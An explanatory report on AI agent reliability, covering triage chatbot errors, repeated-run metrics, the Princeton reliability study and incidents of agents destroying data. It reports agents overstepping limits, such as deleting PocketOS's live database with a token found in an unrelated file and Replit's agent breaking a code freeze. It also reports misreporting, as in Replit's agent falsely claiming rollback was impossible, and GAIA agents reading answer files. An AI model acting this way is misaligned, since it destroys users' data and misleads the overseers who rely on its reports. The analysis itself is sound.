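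Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 (97%) overstated the urgency. They were right in only about 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, whereas ChatGPT Health had been most accurate on cases of intermediate urgency. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases. Needless urgent referrals take up clinicians' time and may teach users to ignore the advice.

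All 23 missed emergencies came with a high confidence rating, but 95.6% of all the chatbots' ratings were high. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, all 23 would still be high about 36% of the time ($0.956^{23} \approx 0.36$), so this result doesn't show that the chatbots rated their confidence higher when they were wrong. A user or a clinic couldn't have used the ratings to pick out the answers that needed checking.

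The miss rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. The test was also unusually easy in one respect, because another LLM wrote the users' messages and was told to include every fact needed to judge the urgency. The median message was 564 words long, whereas a person in a mental health crisis may write one line, or may not realise that anything is wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots would notice missing information and ask for it.

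### Why the error can go either way

A test without a real conversation can overstate or understate how well a chatbot performs. Suppose a chatbot recommends emergency care in 90% of emergencies when it has all the facts, but in only 40% when a crucial fact is missing, and suppose half of users leave that fact out of their first message.

A test with complete messages gives the chatbot 90%. A test with realistic first messages and no follow-up questions gives it 65%. If the chatbot can ask questions, and these bring out the missing fact four times out of five, it gives the right advice in 85% of emergencies:

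$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4) = 0.85.$$

The test with complete messages therefore overrates the chatbot's advice, and the test that allows no questions underrates it. But if a third of the users who get the right advice don't follow it, 57% of users with an emergency go to hospital on the chatbot's advice, which is lower than either test score.

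## Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

In the Oxford trial, two people who described the same brain bleed in very similar words got opposite advice. Such variation can do more damage when an agent acts on its own conclusions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. Running each task once, or publishing only an average, doesn't show whether an agent that has just succeeded at a task would succeed at it again.

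### Success at least once and success every time

Testers who repeat each task can count successes in two ways. The first measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and programmers have used it since 2021 to assess models that write code. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer service simulation. If an agent has a chance $p$ of succeeding at a given task, and its attempts are independent, then

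$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \text{average of } p^k,$$

where both averages are over tasks. With a single attempt, the two measures are the same.

Suppose agent A always solves 80% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Over eight runs of each task, they look very different:

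| | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

Agent B, whose results vary between runs, is better when a program can check the work, because it can retry until it succeeds. If nobody checks the work, agent A is easier to manage because it fails on the same tasks each time, like the clinic system that always failed the same ten questions.

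If someone picks eight different tasks at random, each agent has about a 17% chance of solving them all, despite B's low pass^8. B does worse when the same task comes back repeatedly, as it does when many customers make the same request.

Testers don't know $p$, so they run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \text{average of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

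The second fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

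According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), τ-bench results showed that an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks in one attempt may succeed consistently on only 25% over several attempts. The agents tested are now old, but newer ones can have a similar gap.

### Why repeated runs differ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in web browsers, office programs and other software. One agent, Agent S3 running on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

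In a separate set of tests that ran each task three times, the same agent succeeded in 58% of its attempts. If it had a 58% chance on every task, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them ten times in a row. But its reliability varied by task, and it was dependable on about a third of them, failed every time on about a fifth, and was unpredictable on the rest.

The researchers examined three causes: randomness while the agent runs, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan it follows. They changed one thing at a time and ran each task three times. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved on all three runs.

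| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Feedback after failed attempts | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined over earlier runs | 65% | 66% | 42% |

**Randomness** is the most obvious cause. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses. Even at a temperature of zero, when the model always takes the most probable piece, its output can vary. This is because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it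 adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group depends on how busy the servers are. The group's size can change the order of the arithmetic, and with it the last digits of the probabilities the model calculates for the next piece of text. Usually the difference has no effect, but when two pieces of text are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. The model then builds on that choice, so an agent may word a web search differently, read different sources and reach a different answer.

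Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove this variation from three smaller open models by setting the temperature to zero and using software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how many requests it processes together. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22% to 17% for Qwen. If an agent always did the same thing in an unchanging environment, it would solve each task every time or never, so its average score would equal the share it solved on all three runs. Qwen averaged 29%, well above 17%, so some of the variation must have come from the computer it was operating, perhaps from differences in timing.

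**Ambiguous instructions** allow an agent to do something sensible that the scoring program doesn't accept. When the researchers made the requirements explicit in the instructions, all three models solved more tasks on every run. The researchers took the missing requirements from the scoring program itself, so some of the original failures may have been reasonable readings of a vague request, and might have satisfied a real user.

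The feedback condition helped most overall, especially for Kimi. After a failed attempt, an LLM playing the user explained what was wrong, and the agent could try again up to five times. This only works if the user can tell that the attempt failed. The agent also gets many more than three attempts across the three runs, so the 63% to 71% in the table isn't comparable with an ordinary pass^3.

**Differences in planning** remained after the instructions were clear. The researchers gave the agent a plan based on a summary of what had worked and failed in earlier runs, then repeated the process. This raised GPT-5's result from 58% to 65%. Claude's fell from 67% to 63% after the first plan and recovered to 66% after the second. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects were hard for their feedback system to detect. They also used the correct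 scores, which a company wouldn't usually have, to decide which earlier runs had succeeded.

### How small errors add up over long tasks

An agent can be highly reliable at each step and still usually fail at a long task. If it gets each step right with probability $q$, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, its chance of completing $m$ steps is $q^m$. If it gets 99% of steps right, it would complete only 37% of 100-step tasks ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). To complete 95% of them, it would need to get 99.95% of steps right.

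This calculation is too pessimistic when the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. A programming agent may write a faulty line, see a test fail and correct the line. If it catches nine errors out of ten and repairs them without doing further damage, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks. Agents that finish software jobs that would take a person a day presumably repair many of their own mistakes, but they can't do this when an action is irreversible.

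Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but has a 10% error rate per step on the tenth, perhaps because it misunderstood the request. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% it would complete if every step had a 1% chance of error. So a company can't predict success on long tasks from the average error rate per step.

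The calculation can also overestimate an agent's chance of success. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% during a task, the chance of completing 100 steps falls to about 13%. Rabanser and colleagues describe something similar in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became hostile or declared its love in some long conversations in 2023, leading Microsoft to limit their length. Rabanser and colleagues say that how fast errors accumulate in today's agents is an open question, and that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks lasting minutes. They want tests that run for hours or days and measure whether an agent can return to a saved state after something goes wrong.

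### The Princeton reliability study

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton covers more than repeated success, with twelve measures in four dimensions. The table shows the main ones, each with a maximum of 1.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result | Average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether success survives changed conditions | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
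| Predictability | Whether stated confidence $c$ matches the result $y$ (1 or 0) | $1 -$ average of $(c-y)^2$ |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how seriously | $1 -$ (share of runs with a violation × average severity) |

The consistency score also includes whether the agent takes similar actions and spends a similar amount of time and money on each run. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because averaging it with the others could hide a rare disaster.

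The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. From the first, GAIA, it used 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The answer must match the official one exactly. In the second, τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer while it looks up and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

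The 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out of the original 50 had errors such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. In Princeton's results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53% on the full set and 72% on the 26 sound tasks, which implies about 32% on the faulty ones, so nearly half the test was giving misleading results. Removing the faulty tasks also made most agents look safer, but didn't reliably improve their consistency.

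The researchers normally ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could to reduce randomness, but reasoning models don't let users set it, so random sampling also made their runs vary. GPT-4o wrote five casual rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the researchers renamed data fields, changed date formats, or made tools fail with errors such as timeouts. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

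With five runs, the consistency formula scores a task 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. So few runs make an unpredictable agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with five runs, because some tasks would come out unanimous or four to one by luck. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an error in the formula in an earlier version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were by giving 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so the older consistency scores aren't comparable with the current ones.

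The Princeton team also had to fix the GAIA benchmark. Agents could open a folder containing the official answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that had posted them. For the current results, the team removed the answers from the folder and blocked common websites that host them.

### Which kinds of reliability improved

The next table compares an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, with two newer ones, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, using the tracker's results on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks. These scores fit three runs of each task, not five, since 79.5% is 62 of 78, and 26 tasks run three times make 78 runs. The number of tasks with mixed results and the chance of a repeat success follow from the published scores.

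| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Chance of success on another run after a success | 56% | 87% | 92% |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

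Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency has barely improved, and the second row agrees with them. But the formula treats consistent failure as favourably as consistent success. Claude 3 Haiku got a fairly high score mainly because it failed most tasks every time. For someone who has just watched an agent succeed, the fourth row is more relevant. It depends on the accuracy $a$, the outcome consistency $C$ and the number of runs per task $K$:

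$$\text{chance of a repeat} = \frac{Km-a}{(K-1)a}, \qquad \text{where } m = \frac{C-1+4a}{4}.$$

By that measure, the newer models are much more dependable on this benchmark. But it has so few tasks that a different result on one or two would noticeably change the figures.

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of only 0.60. After one success, its chance of succeeding again was between 76% and 80%, depending on whether the consistency score is based on three or five runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released a month later, had an accuracy of 79.2%, a consistency of 0.84 and a more than 90% chance of repeating a success. Both are recent models from leading companies, so someone choosing between them would need these figures to see the difference.

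Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their costs varied too, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

Robustness to technical faults was high for most models, but the test may have been too easy. It marked 20% of tool calls to fail, but according to the study's description of the software, the test program then retried each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If so, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.02$). A company whose systems often go down can't conclude much from that result. The tests of changed data formats also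 left out larger changes, such as moving to a new database design.

Rewording the request caused more trouble. On GAIA, the worst-affected agent kept only 66% of its normal accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability score on that benchmark kept 77%, which would reduce its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 kept all of it. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording does more harm on GAIA because an agent that misreads an open-ended question may start an entirely different search, whereas an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from. Another possibility is that some rewordings dropped a detail that GAIA's strict marking required. The researchers filtered out very short rewordings but don't describe having people check that the meaning was unchanged.

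**Predictability** improved in calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. On τ-bench, the average gap between the two fell from 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 11 for GPT-5.5. But a calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

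Rabanser and colleagues measured that second ability, called discrimination, using the AUC, which here is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence rating than a failed one. On τ-bench, it rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, it fell from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the newer model answered far more questions correctly. A firm that reviewed only the newer model's low-confidence answers would miss many of its errors.

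**Safety** improved mostly because violations became rarer. The airline agents had to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, avoid changes the customer had not requested and make no exceptions to the policy. An agent could break one of these rules and still count as successful, for example by making the right change to a booking without checking who was asking. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

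Violations became less common, but the remaining ones were not much milder. The study scores each run with a violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation. These scores averaged 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. An average above 0.5 means that at least one of GPT-5.5's five runs with violations scored 1, the most serious rating. The ratings are approximate because another LLM, GPT-4o, assigned them, and five runs are too few to estimate how often a serious violation would occur in use.

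### Whether more capable models solve the problem

Better models won't necessarily be more reliable, because accuracy below 100% doesn't determine how an agent fails, as agents A and B show. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be reliable, but they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

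High average accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is close to 100%, and how close it must be depends on how often the task recurs. If an agent's average accuracy is $a$, its pass^k, the chance that it solves a task on all k runs, is at least $a^k$. With 80% accuracy, this guarantees a pass^10 of only 11%. With 99.9%, it guarantees 99%, but over 1,000 runs the guarantee falls to 37%. A system that handles the same request from thousands of customers therefore needs a much higher success rate than one that a person uses twice a week.

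Princeton added four models released between February and May 2026 to its study, and all were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. Overall reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The study does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Those models have made large gains on paid freelance work, so they may also be more consistent, but checking this would require repeated runs.

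More consistency isn't always better. Someone who asks for ideas may want different ones each time, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the purpose. They also argue that how reliable an agent must be should depend on how much it does on its own. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

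## Rare agent errors with severe consequences

An agent that gets 99.99% of its actions right can still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. If it takes 10,000 actions a month and one in 10,000 destroys something, it would average about one destructive error a month. The chance of a month without any is about 37% ($0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$).

A success rate counts errors but ignores their cost. The expected monthly loss, $L$, includes both:

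$$L = N \times p \times [\,ru + (1-r)c\,].$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions, $p$ is the share that go wrong (frequency), $c$ is the cost of an error that nobody can undo (severity), $r$ is the share of errors that someone can undo (reversibility), and $u$ is the cost of undoing one.

Suppose a billing agent takes 10,000 actions a month and makes 100 small errors that cost $50 each to correct, for a total of $5,000. A database agent takes the same number of actions and makes one error, but that error deletes customer records and costs $100,000. The database agent has the higher success rate, 99.99% against 99%, and does 20 times as much damage. If the company could undo 95% of the deletions for $2,000 each, the expected loss would fall to $6,900 a month without any improvement in the agent. The expected loss can still understate the risk to a small firm, which might survive twenty losses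 of $5,000 but not one of $100,000.

Ordinary benchmarks, such as the 78 airline runs behind GPT-5.5's safety results, are far too small to measure rare destructive errors. To be 95% confident that these errors occur less than once in 10,000 actions, a tester would need about 30,000 actions in a row without one.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's live database

Both sides published accounts of the April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, the car rental software company. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, wrote while the data was still missing. Railway, the company that hosted the database, replied through its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

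1. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one program uses to reach another. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
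3. To delete a volume, a program needs an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.
4. The agent sent Railway a single delete command through its API, the interface that programs use. The API ran the command immediately, without asking for confirmation.
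5. The volume held the live database. The backups stored with it disappeared too, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

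Reports disagree about some basic facts. Crane dates the deletion to Friday 24 April, as does Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then the rental firms were already working from the old backup.

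Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says Railway gave no warning of what the token could do and offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a program can act, such as within one project, rather than what it can do there. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing web domains, and one that covered the live system might still have allowed deletion.

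Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. PocketOS didn't know it could rely on the disaster backups, and for more than a day Railway's staff couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Another Railway customer had already made the same mistake. On 13 April 2026, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API command and lost a live database. It is unclear from the post whether an AI tool was involved. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website. Eleven days later, the agent used the same command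 on PocketOS's database. Railway has since added the 48-hour recovery period to API deletions.

Crane also quotes the first reaction of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who said that this shouldn't be possible and "We have evals for this", meaning tests. Abdelwahab describes automated tests for the agent built into Railway's website, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If Cooper meant those tests, they may have been good, but PocketOS was using a different agent that bypassed the website.

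### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent changed the live system anyway and deleted 1,206 records on executives and nearly as many on companies, according to SaaStr. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration but the data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

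PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent used a token it had found to reach the live system. At Replit, testing and live use shared one database, so the agent already had access to live data. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the test and live databases would be the same.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier state was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Someone who believed the agent could have abandoned recoverable data, so this false statement might have done more lasting damage than the deletion. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks.

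Many accounts say the agent ignored a warning repeated eleven times in capital letters, but sources differ on what the warning was about. SaaStr says it was about the code freeze. In The Register's article, Lemkin mentions it in connection with a database of 4,000 people that the agent had made up.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test and live databases, according to Fortune (2025). According to Replit's current documentation, the databases are separate and the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

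### Why a confession is weak evidence

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, Replit's agent said it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database. Crane's agent gave a longer reply, saying it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this text as a written confession.

An LLM explains itself by predicting plausible text, as ChatGPT did when it assured Steven Schwartz that its invented cases were real. In both incidents, the conversation already included the deletion and an unhappy user asking about it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a self-explanation as a separate computation, made after the answer, that may never use the information behind the original decision and could instead construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. The paper adds that reading more transcripts can't settle which happened, because both can produce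 the same words. Researchers would have to examine the computation inside the model.

The user's tone can also affect the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, among the reasons to doubt what models say about themselves. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin was so harsh with Replit's agent that he had it write a grovelling apology to the company's support team. A request like that is likely to produce remorseful text regardless of what caused the deletion.

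A model can readily describe its own bias and still act on it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged people's ages from their writing, learned the true ages and then explained their errors. One especially self-critical model used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet the bias affected its judgements more than any other model's.

Self-explanations still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that seeing a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A confession may contain useful clues, but someone has to check them against other evidence.

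A company could easily use logs to check parts of the PocketOS confession, such as which command the agent ran, whether anyone had asked for it, and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first. It couldn't use them to confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The agent also overstated its case, because the rule it quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands, which manage versions of code, and deleting a database volume isn't one. A company that took the confession at face value might wrongly conclude that the agent had broken a clear rule.

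Testers could get better evidence by rebuilding the situation with dummy data and running the agent a few hundred times. In half the runs, they could remove the stray token or label the volume as live, then compare the number of deletions with the other half. A large difference would show that the change mattered, whatever explanation the agent gave.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A system can also cause a loss just by giving a customer the wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal considered a chatbot's advice to Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, a traveller could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's policy, which the chatbot's reply linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

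Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal summarised this argument as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

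The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case can't be counted as an LLM hallucination. But it shows how a small error can become expensive, since a chatbot may give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question, and 1,000 such claims would cost about C$650,000. Restricted permissions and backups wouldn't have helped, because the chatbot only answered a question.

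### The model's judgement or the company's safeguards

People disagree about whether the model or the systems around it are mainly to blame for incidents like these. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's API needed fixing but also blames the way agents work. A person knows that a business depends on its live database and will usually stop and ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Crane mostly blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. Both have an interest in the answer. Railway sold the hosting, and PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup of its own elsewhere.

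The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What changes | If the model's judgement is the main cause | If permissions and backups are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A better model gets the same access | Severe losses become much rarer | Severe losses continue, and people cause some of them |
| The same model gets restricted access, and deletions are delayed | The agent does serious damage in other ways | Most wrong deletions do little harm |
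| People and agents do the same work with the same access | Agents make more destructive errors per action | The two make them at similar rates |

The choice of model may affect how often an agent destroys data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether models can complete a task without overwriting data that testers have deliberately put in the way. GPT-5.5 avoided the damage 88% of the time, while scores in the newer GPT-5.6 family ranged from 83% for the largest model to 73% for the smallest. The newest flagship therefore did slightly worse than its predecessor. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user had asked for more often, though still rarely. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, which it removed for GPT-5.6. The test tasks were designed to cause trouble, so these rates don't predict how often the models destroy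 data in ordinary work.

Newer models still make the same kind of mistake. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", July 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. The backups restored only part of the data. The incident supports both explanations, because the model confused the two databases and the developer had given it unrestricted access.

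The customer's deletion of the wrong volume on 13 April is the best evidence for blaming the safeguards, at least if no AI tool was involved. The API would have carried out that command for anyone with a suitable token. Crane concludes from this that a restriction in the API can stop a model, whereas a written rule is only advice.

In the expected-loss formula, a better model reduces $p$ and better safeguards increase $r$, and a company can do both. For destructive actions, it makes sense to improve the safeguards first, because the company can test them by deleting a dummy database, timing the recovery and trying the agent's token on things it shouldn't be able to access. It is much harder to check that a new model has reduced a one-in-10,000 error to one in 100,000. Safeguards also protect against careless employees and thieves. For a system like Air Canada's, however, most of the improvement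 has to come from more accurate answers.

Agents may also cause more losses than equally careful people because, as Abdelwahab points out, they move faster and take more steps. If a person and an agent both make one destructive error in 10,000 actions, and the agent takes ten times as many actions a day, it will make ten times as many destructive errors. A safeguard that was adequate when an engineer deleted a volume twice a year may not be enough when an agent does so more often.

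### How often it happens

Like Charlotin's database of court decisions, incident reports can't show how common these errors are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security products, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, out of an unknown number of actions. News outlets also favour dramatic cases, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, and don't report on agents that stop to ask before deleting something.

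*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take, from Anthropic's public API. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month would take about 80 irreversible ones. If one in 1,000 of those was a serious mistake, the agent would cause about one irreversible accident a year, instead of the one a month in the opening example. The mistake rate is invented, because Anthropic measured how many actions were irreversible but not how many were wrong. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wanted.

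The figures have other limits. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic also warns that reassuring averages can hide the most dangerous uses, and a single call like the one at PocketOS would barely change an average over a million calls.

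OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides more recent data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement because the tasks were realistic and their number is known. But flags don't measure actual damage, and the card doesn't state how often either model was flagged. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

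Railway may now be able to measure the error rate directly. Since every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, it could count how many deletions customers make and how many they reverse. The result would be approximate, because some reversals would be changes of mind and some mistakes would go unnoticed until after the 48 hours. If Railway could also tell which commands came from agents, it could compare how often agents' and people's deletions are reversed. That would test the disputed claim that agents make more destructive errors per action.

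## Why people checking AI output miss its errors

Companies often rely on people to catch an AI system's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But reviewers can catch only a small share of the errors if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

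Researchers have studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and military work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks tend to neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling well. Experts become complacent as well as novices, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*.

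### How a better tool can let more errors through

If a tool makes errors at a rate $q$ and reviewers catch a share $s$ of them, the rate of errors that get through is

$$E = q(1-s).$$

Suppose a tool gets 10% of documents wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Of 1,000 documents, 100 contain an error and reviewers miss 10 of them. A better tool gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 40% of its errors. Of 1,000 documents, 20 contain an error and reviewers miss 12. To beat the old tool's result, they would have to catch more than half of the new tool's errors.

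People can catch a smaller share of errors because they check less or because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Checking less can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if the tool gets more than about 0.85% of drafts wrong ($5/(600-10)$).

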